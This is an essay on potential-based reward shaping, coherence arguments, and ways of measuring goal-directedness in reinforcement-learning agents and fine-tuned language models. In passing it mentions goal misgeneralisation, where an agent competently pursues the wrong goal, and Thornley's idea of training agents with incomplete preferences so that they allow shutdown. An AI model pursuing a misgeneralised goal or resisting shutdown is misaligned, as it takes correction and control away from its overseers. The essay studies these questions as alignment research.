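The temporal-difference error, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, is the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward with $\Phi = V$. A learner with a value function therefore turns a sparse reward into a dense signal even if the designer adds no shaping reward.

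Suppose the corridor agent steps left or right with equal probability and has learned the value of each position under this policy, which is about 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70 at positions 2, 3 and 4. From position 3, a step right gives an error of $0.9 \times 0.70 - 0.45 \approx 0.18$ and a step left gives about −0.18, although neither step earns any reward. An algorithm that makes actions more likely after positive errors will learn to go right from these errors alone. At position 0 the errors are only 0.017 and −0.017, about a tenth as large.

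By the same telescoping sum, with the value of a terminal state set to zero, the discounted errors over an episode add up to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t = G_0 - V(s_0)$$

The errors redistribute the return over the steps and add only a constant that depends on the starting state. If the estimates are wrong, individual errors can mislead the agent, but their sum still ranks complete runs correctly.

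*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this idea to describe a good training signal for computer-checked proofs, where the only task reward comes at the end. If the potential were the true value function, the added term would be positive for each valid step, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The true value function is unknown, so the paper treats this signal as an ideal to imitate.

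A learned potential also changes as training goes on. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training and relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that policy invariance survives such changes. The result requires each step to use the potential in force on departure for $\Phi(s)$ and the one in force on arrival for $\Phi(s')$:

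$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Bahrpeyma points out that this easily goes wrong when an algorithm learns from stored transitions. If it recomputes the arrival term with a newer potential but keeps the old departure term, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both is consistent at any one moment, but the learner then faces a series of differently shaped tasks. He also argues that when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those estimates and does not automatically carry over to the original environment.

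### What the theorem leaves open

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged is useful because it changes how the agent learns. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) build a potential from earlier experience and a few expert demonstrations. They explain that it guides exploration because the agent's value estimates are inaccurate at first. With limited data, the shaping reward biases the agent towards actions that raise the potential. They strengthen this effect by starting training with a very low discount factor, while keeping the original $\gamma$ inside $F$. With a discount factor of zero, the agent simply follows the potential, so the quality of the data used to build the potential limits how well the agent behaves. They therefore raise the discount factor to its proper value during training.

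The theorem gives no guarantee about the learned policy if training stops before the bias has worn off. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and direct exploration away from productive areas. Training can also miss an optimum that the shaped reward preserves, as Trott, Zheng and colleagues found in a maze experiment in *Keeping Your Distance*, although their reward was not potential-based. Agents received 1 for ending an episode at the goal and otherwise minus the remaining distance. Ending at the goal was still the best outcome, but PPO with this reward never reached the goal in five runs because learning stalled at local optima, where every small change looked worse.

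Shaping can also cause precision problems when a neural network estimates the values. At position 0 in the corridor, going right is worth 0.656 and going left and then right is worth 0.590, a difference of 10% of the larger value. If the potential is minus the distance, the values become 5.656 and 5.590. The difference is still 0.066, but that is now just over 1% of the larger value, so a network whose estimates are off by a few per cent may rank the actions wrongly.

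Even a fully successful agent may behave differently from one trained without shaping, because shaping preserves the set of optimal policies but can change which one the agent learns. The agent crossing a grid had 20 equally short routes. If the potential rises faster for steps right than for steps up, all 20 still have equal returns, but a learner that follows the early shaping rewards will probably settle on a route that goes right first. This doesn't affect the return on the training grid, but it matters if a vase stands on that route, or if the agent later meets a grid where going right first leads to a dead end. The theorem does not cover environments outside training, so it doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

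Shaping can also change what a network has to represent. An unshaped agent's value estimates in the corridor rise from 0.656 to 1 as it approaches the goal, so its network has to encode something about distance. With $V_*$ as the potential, the shaped agent's correct estimate is zero in every state. Both agents walk right from every position, but a researcher could recover the distance to the goal only from the unshaped agent's value estimates.

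## When behaviour is evidence of a terminal goal

An observer can infer something about an agent's reward function from its behaviour only by limiting which reward functions to consider, because every policy is optimal for some reward function.

### Every policy maximises something

Suppose the corridor has no exit, so episodes never end, and an agent walks back and forth between positions 2 and 3 forever. Call its policy $\pi$ and define a reward function that pays 1 for whatever $\pi$ does:

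$$r_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its return is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. No policy can receive more than 1 per step, so $\pi$ is optimal. The proof uses no other facts about the corridor or the policy, so it works for any deterministic policy in any endless environment. For a policy that chooses at random, the reward function can give 1 for every action the policy might take.

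The reward $r_\pi$ needs a small correction when episodes can end. In the original corridor, "always go right" is not optimal for its own $r_\pi$, because turning back at position 4 gives a higher return than finishing, as it did with a large bonus for each move right. A reward of 0 for the policy's own action and −1 for any other fixes this, because the policy's return is then 0 and no return can be higher.

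In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose to learn reward functions from users' feedback, and they use the same idea to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let $H$ be the set of histories, or sequences of observations and actions, in which the agent behaves as the user wants. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as its history stays in $H$, every optimal policy behaves as the user wants. But the proof would also work if $H$ contained only histories of pointless twitching.

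Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against a popular inference from "coherence arguments". According to these arguments, an agent will sometimes give up something it values for nothing unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of some numerical score over the possible outcomes. A very capable AI system would avoid such losses and so should look like a maximiser, from which some people concluded that it would pursue goals. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot with a random number generator wired to its motors maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact twitches it makes and 0 to anything else, but nobody would say that it has a goal. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed systems, but that is a prediction about people and does not follow from the coherence arguments.

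In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. He thinks the sign of goal-directed behaviour is that it is useful, not just possible, to model the system as a maximiser. The function $r_\pi$ is useless for this because an observer has to know the whole policy to write it down, and learns nothing from it about what the agent would do anywhere else. "Reward at position 5", by contrast, lets the observer predict the agent's action at every position.

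Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, and argues that coherence still puts pressure on agents to become goal-directed. The strength of that pressure must depend on how much an agent loses by being incoherent. An agent that burns fuel pacing between positions 2 and 3, and needs the fuel for something else, would gain by stopping, while the agent in the endless corridor would gain nothing.

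### Reward only at the end

The triviality proof requires a reward function that can reward any action at any step. In August 2024, AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published a toy theorem without this assumption. In their setup, a deterministic world runs for $T$ steps, and the only reward comes at the end, depends on the final state, and is not discounted. The policy may depend on both the state and the time.

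Starting from the final values, one can work backwards to the best result achievable from each earlier state:

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s', t+1)$$

This is the undiscounted Bellman equation for the unrewarded part of the corridor. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest available value.

If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell set this case aside. The question is then whether a policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal. For example, an agent in a world with two states, A and B, can stay or move at every step. If its policy is optimal, the final state it chooses at the last step, whether from A or from B, must be worth at least as much as the other.

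| From A | From B | What optimality requires | Optimal for unequal values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Move to A | A ≥ B | Yes, if A is worth more |
| Move to B | Stay | B ≥ A | Yes, if B is worth more |
| Move to B | Move to A | B ≥ A and A ≥ B | No |
| Stay | Stay | A ≥ B and B ≥ A | No |

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is or move between two states, A and B. If it always moves, it chooses B when it is at A and A when it is at B. No ranking of A and B explains both choices. The same is true of an agent that always stays, because it chooses A when it is at A and B when it is at B.

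Only the last step matters in this world, because the agent can reach either state from anywhere. An agent that switches states nine times and ends in A at the tenth step is still optimal if only A has value, so wasting time does not disqualify a policy under the theorem. Exactly half of the policies that can vary with time are optimal for some assignment of unequal values to the two states, however long the run.

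In larger worlds, earlier choices matter too. Suppose the agent can reach both X and Y from each of two states at time $t-1$, and its policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires $V(X,t) \ge V(Y,t)$ and the second requires the reverse, so the two values are equal.

An optimal policy that is at X at time $t$ ends in a final state with value $V(X,t)$, and one that is at Y ends in a final state with value $V(Y,t)$. Since $V(X,t) = V(Y,t)$, the two final states must have equal values. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and both lead to the same two staircases. The left staircase leads only to room A and the right one only to room B. An agent that takes the left staircase after entering by the front door, but the right one after entering by the side door,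 can be optimal only if A and B are worth the same.

If A must equal B and B must equal C, then A must also equal C. A cycle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, likewise forces all its members to be equal. If these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where every final state has the same value. Otherwise, the observer can sort the final states into groups whose members must be equal, and rank the groups so that the policy never ends in a lower group when its choices could have led it to a higher one. Using each group's rank as its value then makes the policy optimal.

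Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal, but Wentworth and Lorell note that the theorem extends to policies that come close. If an agent never picks an option worth more than $\varepsilon$ less than the best one, an inconsistent choice between A and B shows that their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. These margins can add up along a chain, so a link between A and Z through 25 other choices may give little information about how much their values differ.

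Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a nontrivial property only in states that a goal doesn't directly reward. They compare this with electric fields, where charges placed freely can produce any field, but the possible fields in a region without charges are much more restricted. For a policy, the equivalent of that region is a stretch of states without reward, so a sparse reward function leaves much more behaviour to test for coherence than a dense one.

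### Testing a region without reward

Rewards need not come only at a fixed final time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests drawing a boundary around a part of an MDP that contains no reward and treating the ways out as terminal states, which may have rewards. An observer can then check three things:

- When the policy goes to an exit, does it take the shortest path?
- For each pair of exits, is there a number $k$ such that the policy always goes to one of them unless the other is at least $k$ steps closer?
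- Do these comparisons put all the exits in a single ranking?

Suppose the corridor has an exit at each end, with reward $R_0$ for reaching position 0 and $R_5$ for reaching position 5. An agent goes left from position 1 and right from positions 2, 3 and 4. Going right from position 2 is optimal only if $0.9^2 R_5 \ge 0.9\,R_0$, so $R_5$ must be at least 1.11 times $R_0$. Going left from position 1 is optimal only if $R_0 \ge 0.9^3 R_5$, so $R_5$ can be at most 1.37 times $R_0$. We can therefore infer from four choices that the agent acts as if position 5 were worth between 11% and 37% more than position 0.

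This corridor has 16 deterministic policies, because the agent can go left or right from each of four positions. Only five of them are optimal for some pair of positive rewards, namely those that go left up to some point and right beyond it, including the two that always go the same way. With 20 positions between the exits, only 21 of about a million policies qualify, so a policy picked at random has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of qualifying. All of the million or so policies are optimal for some dense reward function. Finding that a policy is consistent with a reward at the exits is therefore informative.

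The restriction to positive rewards matters, however. An agent that paces between positions 2 and 3 from wherever it starts is not optimal for any positive rewards, but it is optimal if both exits carry a penalty, because it never reaches them. If the observer also allows penalties and zero rewards, 15 of the 16 policies are optimal for some pair of exit rewards that are not both zero. The exception is the policy that exits when it starts at position 1 or 4 but paces between 2 and 3 when it starts at either of those. So the observer has to specify in advance both where the reward may be and whether it can be zero or negative.

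### Who decides what counts as an outcome

The theorem assumes that the agent values outcomes, and Shah argues that this assumption needs its own justification. People often care about how they achieve something as well as whether they achieve it. Someone who wants to get out of debt may also want to act honestly, even when a lie would speed things up. Training that rewards only outcomes might produce agents that care only about outcomes, but whether it does is an empirical question.

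Ngo's version of the test can allow for an agent that cares somewhat about how it reaches its goal. Suppose an agent crosses a grid to the far corner and takes a two-step detour around a vase. It fails the shortest-path check if only the corner may have a reward, but passes if the observer excludes the vase's square from the reward-free region and allows a penalty there. With one such exception, most of the grid still serves as a test. But an observer who adds an exception for every unexpected action ends up with $r_\pi$, the reward function that fits any behaviour. Exceptions are only credible if the observer chooses them before seeing the behaviour or counts them against the hypothesis.

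A similar problem arises from how the observer describes the states. In the building with two doors, the agent that went to A from the front door and to B from the side door looked inconsistent. If the description of each room includes the door the agent came in by, there are four final states instead of two. The agent is then optimal if "A by the front door" and "B by the side door" each have a value of 1. When states include the full history, no two paths lead to the same state, so the observer never sees the agent face the same choice twice. In the world with A and B, a ten-step run that starts in A has two possible final states but 1,024 possible histories.

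Wentworth answers, in the online discussion *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, that the objectives must be things we care about for some independent reason. We can always invent an objective that a given system maximises, but that doesn't show that the system does as well as it could with money or energy, or that it is good at steering some distant part of the world. This requirement keeps the test from being trivial, but the result then depends on which outcomes the observer lists. An agent that cares which door it used will fail a test that lists only the rooms. The observer can then rule out that the agent wants to be in a particular room, but not that it wants something else.

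### Hidden information and preparation

Wentworth and Lorell's proof also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. They expect the proof to extend easily to simple randomness in the transitions, but they say it fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state.

For example, suppose the agent in the world with A and B can't tell the two states apart, starts in A with 90% probability, and wants to end in A. Staying put at every step succeeds 90% of the time, and no other plan does better. But an observer who can see the true state will see the agent stay in A in most runs and in B in the rest, which is the inconsistent policy in the last row of the table.

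The observer could instead treat the agent's beliefs as the states. That restores consistency in this example, but the observer now has to infer the beliefs as well. An agent that thinks it is probably in B, and wants to be there, would also stay put, so the same behaviour fits opposite goals depending on what the agent believes.

An agent with limited information may also take actions that make its next steps easier without bringing it closer to its goal. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) argues that reward maximisation does not explain such behaviour well when the agent's observations are not a Markov state, that is, when they leave out something relevant to what will happen next. Its examples include people rearranging a workspace before starting work and expert Tetris players rotating falling pieces on the screen more often than necessary instead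 of imagining the rotation.

Harutyunyan and colleagues distinguish two questions. The first is whether such an action ends up increasing reward, and they think that it may and should. The second is whether maximising reward is the principle that drives it, and they think that it isn't. They propose a different drive, which they call "coherence". They use the word for a good fit between the agent and its environment, not for consistent choices. To express this fit, they represent a feature of the environment $\phi$ and the agent's weight for it $w$ as complex numbers, each with a size and an angle $\theta$, and multiply them:

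$$w^*\phi = |w||\phi|\,\big[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i\,\sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)\big]$$

When the angles match, the imaginary part is zero and the real part is at its maximum. When they differ, the imaginary part represents the agent's confusion, and actions such as tidying a desk are meant to reduce it. Harutyunyan and colleagues present this as a conceptual proposal and leave algorithms for later work.

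Harutyunyan and colleagues argue for a separate drive partly because standard algorithms struggle to learn preparatory actions, which bring no reward until much later. This difficulty in learning doesn't show that such actions lack instrumental value. As they acknowledge, the complete history of observations is always a Markov state. For an agent that could use this state, writing something down would be worthwhile whenever it led to enough reward later, just as stepping to position 3 is worthwhile on the way to position 5.

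The Tetris players show a weakness in the shortest-path check, though. Their extra rotations probably save them mental effort. An observer whose model leaves out that effort would count the rotations as wasted moves and conclude that the players are not fully pursuing a high score.

### Agents that do not rank every outcome

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a more basic objection, that there are no coherence theorems. Thornley uses the term for a proof that an agent must act like a maximiser of expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite and found that none of them proves this claim about agents.

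The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It states that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

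An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it always has to choose something. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this attitude a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

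The usual argument against such gaps is that a series of trades can leave an agent worse off. An agent with the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. It has no preference between the options in either trade, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule does not require it to fill the gap or to act against any of its preferences.

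This kind of agent shows what Thornley's objection means for the toy theorem. Suppose an agent starts with one item, receives one offer to exchange it, and keeps its item unless the offer is clearly better. It then chooses as follows.

| It has | It can exchange this for | It ends with | What optimality requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | Album | Egg | Egg ≥ album |
| Album | Egg and a dollar | Album | Album ≥ egg and a dollar |
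| Egg | Egg and a dollar | Egg and a dollar | Egg and a dollar ≥ egg |

The three requirements form a circle, so the policy is optimal only if all three items have the same value. By the theorem's standard, the agent is completely incoherent. But it adds the dollar to the egg whenever it can, and it never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. Failing the test shows that no single ranking explains the agent's choices, but the agent may still have preferences and may not lose anything as a result.

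The theorem itself still holds, because it isn't about dominated strategies or what capable agents must be like. In the same online discussion, Wentworth disagrees with some of Thornley's arguments but accepts a point close to the central one, that the classic theorems assume properties that powerful agents don't obviously have. A theorem that started from power itself would first need a good mathematical definition of a powerful agent.

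Some people replied to Thornley that they use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any theorem relevant to how coherent an agent is. Thornley answered that such theorems exist but can't establish that advanced agents will be representable as maximisers, though there may be other reasons to expect this of agents trained in standard ways. The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley thinks that training agents to have incomplete preferences is a promising way to make them allow shutdown.

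Randomness can also hide a clear preference. One participant in the discussion describes an agent that balances utility against the variety of its actions, choosing an action with utility $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. The participant compares this agent to language models trained on human feedback. If A is worth 1 more than B and $\beta = 1$, the agent chooses A 73% of the time. Under an exact test based on individual choices, A and B will count as equal, because the agent sometimes chooses each over the other. Measures of how well a goal explains behaviour can detect the preference.

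### From consistent choices to a goal

Even if a policy passes the test with a reward function that the observer chose beforehand, the rewarded exit may be only an instrumental goal. For example, a delivery robot might take the shortest path to its charger from every room. Within those rooms, its behaviour is consistent with a reward for reaching the charger, but also with a reward for deliveries that it can make only with a full battery. The observer can't tell which reward is correct, because everything that happens after charging lies outside the test region.

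The observer could learn more by studying a larger region that includes both the charger and the deliveries, and by setting up runs in which the robot has nothing left to deliver. If the robot still goes to charge, charging looks more like a terminal goal. But this evidence is ambiguous, because if charging was always useful in training, the robot may do it out of habit or because it wrongly expects more deliveries.

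Passing the test also does not show how the policy works. In the corridor with 20 positions between two exits, one agent might compute its distance to each exit, weigh those distances against the rewards and pick the better exit. Another might look up its position in a table with 20 entries, each marked "left" or "right". If their choices match, both pass, although only the first represents the exits.

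Moving one of the exits would distinguish these two agents, since only the first would adjust. But an agent using a table with an entry for every combination of position and exit arrangement would also adjust. With 20 positions and 100 arrangements, the table would need 2,000 entries, which a neural network could easily store. A table becomes less plausible as the policy handles more situations correctly, especially ones that were not in its training. A researcher has to examine the network's internal workings to find out whether it computes distances.

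## Measuring goal-directedness with sparse reward functions

A pass-or-fail test is of limited use for imperfect agents, so several researchers have proposed a score instead. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), a project that Ngo mentored, proposes the score that relies most directly on sparsity. It compares how often a policy arises from optimising for random rewards with how often it arises by chance.

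### Three ways to draw a policy

Xu and Rivera start with an environment that has no reward function and draw policies for it in three ways:

1. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a random action for each state.
2. Uniform reward sampling (URS) gives every transition an independent random reward between −1 and 1, then picks an optimal policy for those rewards.
3. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same, but gives random rewards to only $k$ randomly chosen transitions and leaves the rest at or near zero.

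They expect USS to produce the most goal-directed policies, because an agent with few rewards has to look many steps ahead. Sparsity is also a proxy for simplicity. A sparse reward function has to specify rewards for only a few states, whereas one that rewards a policy for whatever it does has to specify a reward for every state.

The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these schemes, for example

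$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})}$$

A score of 1 means the policy is equally likely under both. One can replace URS with USS in the numerator, or divide USS by URS to examine sparsity specifically. To allow for imperfect agents, the last step of URS or USS can pick a policy whose return is only close to the best.

In most environments there are far too many reward functions to compute these probabilities directly. Xu and Rivera therefore draw half their policies from each scheme and train a classifier to tell them apart. If $p$ is the probability that $\pi$ came from URS, Bayes' theorem gives

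$$p = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{URS}) + P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = G(\pi)$$

The score is simply the classifier's odds.

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or move at every step. Each state has an independent random reward, which the agent earns whenever it enters the state or stays there. The best policy is to go to the better state and stay there, so "always go to A" and "always go to B" are each optimal half the time. UPS produces each of the four policies a quarter of the time, so these two score $\frac{1}{2} / \frac{1}{4} = 2$. Always moving and always staying are never optimal, so they score 0. An ideal classifier would give "always go to A" a 2/3 probability of coming from URS, which corresponds to odds of 2, equal to the policy's score.

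These scores agree with the test based on final outcomes, which accepted the same two policies. But the agreement depends on rewards being assigned to states rather than transitions. If the only reward is a positive one for the transition from A to B, endless cycling is optimal, because the agent has to return to A before it can collect the reward again. If that reward is negative, the agent should stay in A, and at B it is indifferent between staying and moving to A. The middle column below averages over all four transitions and both signs, with ties broken uniformly at random. In the last column, every transition has a random reward and the discount factor is close to 1.

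| Policy | Rewards on both states | Reward on one transition | Rewards on all transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Always go to B | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Always move | 0 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a reward on one transition, cycling scores highest of the four policies. The USS-to-URS ratio, which is that column divided by the last one, is 1.29 for cycling and only 0.71 for going to A or B. The ratio is highest for always staying, which is sometimes the best way to avoid a single penalty but almost never the best response to a full set of rewards. The results may be better in larger environments, but the example shows that the score is meaningful only after someone has decided what may carry reward.

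A high score also doesn't mean that a policy is closer to optimal for its goal. Suppose the corridor has an exit at each end and four positions between them, and the exits have independent random rewards between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, always going right is optimal 36% of the time, and multiplying by the 16 possible policies gives a score of 5.8. Going left from position 1 and right from the others is optimal only when the right exit is worth 11% to 37% more than the left, and it scores 1.4. Each policy is optimal for its own range of rewards, and $G$ is higher for the first because its range is wider.

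### Random environments and a taxi game

Xu and Rivera's first experiment used 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and every state had a self-loop, an action that kept the agent in that state. They sampled half the policies with USS and half with UPS, then trained classifiers on features of each policy.

The number of self-loops best predicted a policy's source, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, then how long the policy takes to settle into a loop. Policies made for rewards had fewer self-loops and more reachable states than random policies. This fits the theory that optimal policies tend to keep options open, but a simpler explanation is that a random policy gets stuck wherever it happens to choose a self-loop, while a policy made for rewards stops only where doing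 so earns more reward. Combining features added at most about four percentage points of accuracy, and a neural network did little better than logistic regression.

This experiment shows that optimised policies differ from random ones, but it reveals little about sparsity. Xu and Rivera drew $k$ uniformly from 1 to the number of transitions, so on average about half the transitions had a reward. Their features and classifiers were not good enough to separate USS from URS policies in these MDPs. In MDPs with random transition probabilities, even optimal and random policies were hard to tell apart. When they solved 10,000 reward functions, no policy came up more than three times, whether or not the rewards were sparse. But with about a million possible policies, 10,000 draws would rarely repeat a policy even if some were several times as likely as others.

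The second experiment used Taxi, a small game in the Gym collection of test environments, with 500 states and 6 actions. Xu and Rivera trained 50 agents with random rewards on 1% of the states and 50 with random rewards on all of them. A graph neural network could distinguish the two groups of policies well, so sparse and dense rewards did lead to different behaviour. The remaining question was whether these differences were related to goals.

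Several checks suggest that the classifier didn't reliably detect reward sparsity. Agents trained on the taxi game's own reward, which is −1 except for deliveries and illegal pickups or drop-offs, should have been rated sparse. The classifier rated them strongly dense, however long they had trained. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, whereas an agent with a random reward on a state can collect it repeatedly. The classifier may have learned to recognise agents that settle somewhere.

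Xu and Rivera then changed 70 to 80 actions in each taxi policy, so that it got stuck in loops and was no longer optimal for any set of distant outcomes. The classifier's ratings hardly changed, which they call strong evidence that the classifier does not measure coherence in Wentworth's sense. They describe the Taxi results overall as inconclusive.

Another of their checks is less damaging than it looks. If only distant outcomes matter, each action's value should equal the discounted value of the best next action, so they tracked the gap

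$$\big|\,Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big|$$

as a taxi agent learned. The gap grew. But if all estimates start at zero, the gap is zero before the agent has learned anything, and once the estimates are correct it equals the size of the immediate reward, which is 1 for an ordinary step. The growth therefore shows that the agent was learning its reward function, and is no sign of incoherence.

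### Language models trained on a few tokens

In the third experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the usual training loss penalises it for giving a low probability to each correct token. The "dense" models learned from every token in a text, and the "sparse" ones from one or ten tokens chosen at random. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to tell dense from sparse models by their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

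The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. From sparsest to densest, it ranked the one-token models first, then the ten-token models, then the all-token models, although it had not been trained on any ten-token models. A classifier trained on ten-token and all-token models ranked them the same way. Accuracy was above 70% for the dense models. A more tentative test used a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A classifier labelled this model sparse about 66% of the time.

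It is doubtful that a sparse token loss resembles a sparse reward. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on token $i$ of a text with $N$ tokens. If training picks one token $I$ at random, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_I] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

which is exactly the dense loss for that text. The two kinds of training therefore have the same optimum, and the sparse kind is just noisier. In the corridor, by contrast, moving from a bonus for every step right to a reward at the goal alone could change the best policy.

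The token loss also lacks the delay that is supposed to make sparse rewards produce far-sighted agents. During this training, the model predicts each token from the correct text so far, so its earlier predictions don't affect what comes later. It also doesn't have to search for the right answer, because the loss depends directly on the correct token.

A more ordinary explanation is that the classifier detected how much each model had learned. In a 200-token text, a one-token model learns from only 0.5% of the tokens. The classifier's accuracy increased with the number of training steps, which fits this explanation. Training some models on every token of far fewer texts would test it. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may have picked up features of the fine-tuning process, and call for tests with other models and training settings.

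Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this kind of probing can work at all, because networks can pursue the same goal through very different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, and a second classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task the network had learned. This result does not transfer directly to Xu and Rivera's method, which used activations instead of raw weights and measured how goal-directed a network was rather than which task it had learned.

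### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a utility function $U$ and each level of performance, it uses the most random policy that performs that well. In an MDP these policies form a family $\pi_\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ means acting at random and a large $\beta$ means almost always choosing the best action. The score is

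$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The second logarithm is the score for guessing at random, so MEG is never negative.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 if both directions are given a probability of 0.5, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative. Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant doesn't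 change MEG, and MEG is always zero if the agent cannot affect what the utility function measures.

When the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, so it also depends on what those functions can reward. In the world with A and B, an agent that cycles between them forever spends half its time in each state, so it scores 0 if utility can depend only on the state, but gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the transition. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal very little.

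Measured goal-directedness also depends on the starting state. An agent that always stays put looks fully directed at A if every run begins in A, but not directed at anything if half the runs begin in B. MEG covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes blows the agent off course. The reward was 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They widened the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of an optimal policy at each size, both for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function a neural network could find.

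| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score falls by about half as the goal widens, although not steadily, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. Spatially sparse rewards therefore give stronger evidence, since a small target is harder to hit by accident. The second score stays high because the agent always goes to the nearest goal squares, and so behaves like an agent whose goal is only those squares. An observer using the second score would attribute a narrower goal to the agent than the one the designer rewarded. The neural network's search finds only a lower bound, which probably explains why 34.3 is less than 37.8 in the first row.

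An agent that chose a random action a tenth of the time scored surprisingly low, only 2.4 for the true reward. In MEG's model, mistakes that lose a lot of utility are rare, but this agent made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. At the best-fitting $\beta$, the model policy has the same average utility as the agent, so an agent that keeps falling off the cliff gets a low $\beta$ and looks nearly random.

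MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about instrumental goals. If an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. If the delivery robot's movements affect its deliveries only through whether it charges, the robot scores at least as high for charging as for delivering, so MEG can't identify the terminal goal either. But an observer interested in distant goals can look for evidence of them in the agent's near-term behavior.

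Computing MEG requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be intractable in many large environments.

### Agents and devices

Xu and Rivera's UPS baseline compares goal-directed behavior with random behavior, as does MEG. But a robot that turns right at every wall is far from random and may still have no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares the hypothesis that the system is an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal, with the hypothesis that it is a device, which simply maps inputs to outputs. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, which is updated using Bayes' theorem as the system acts.

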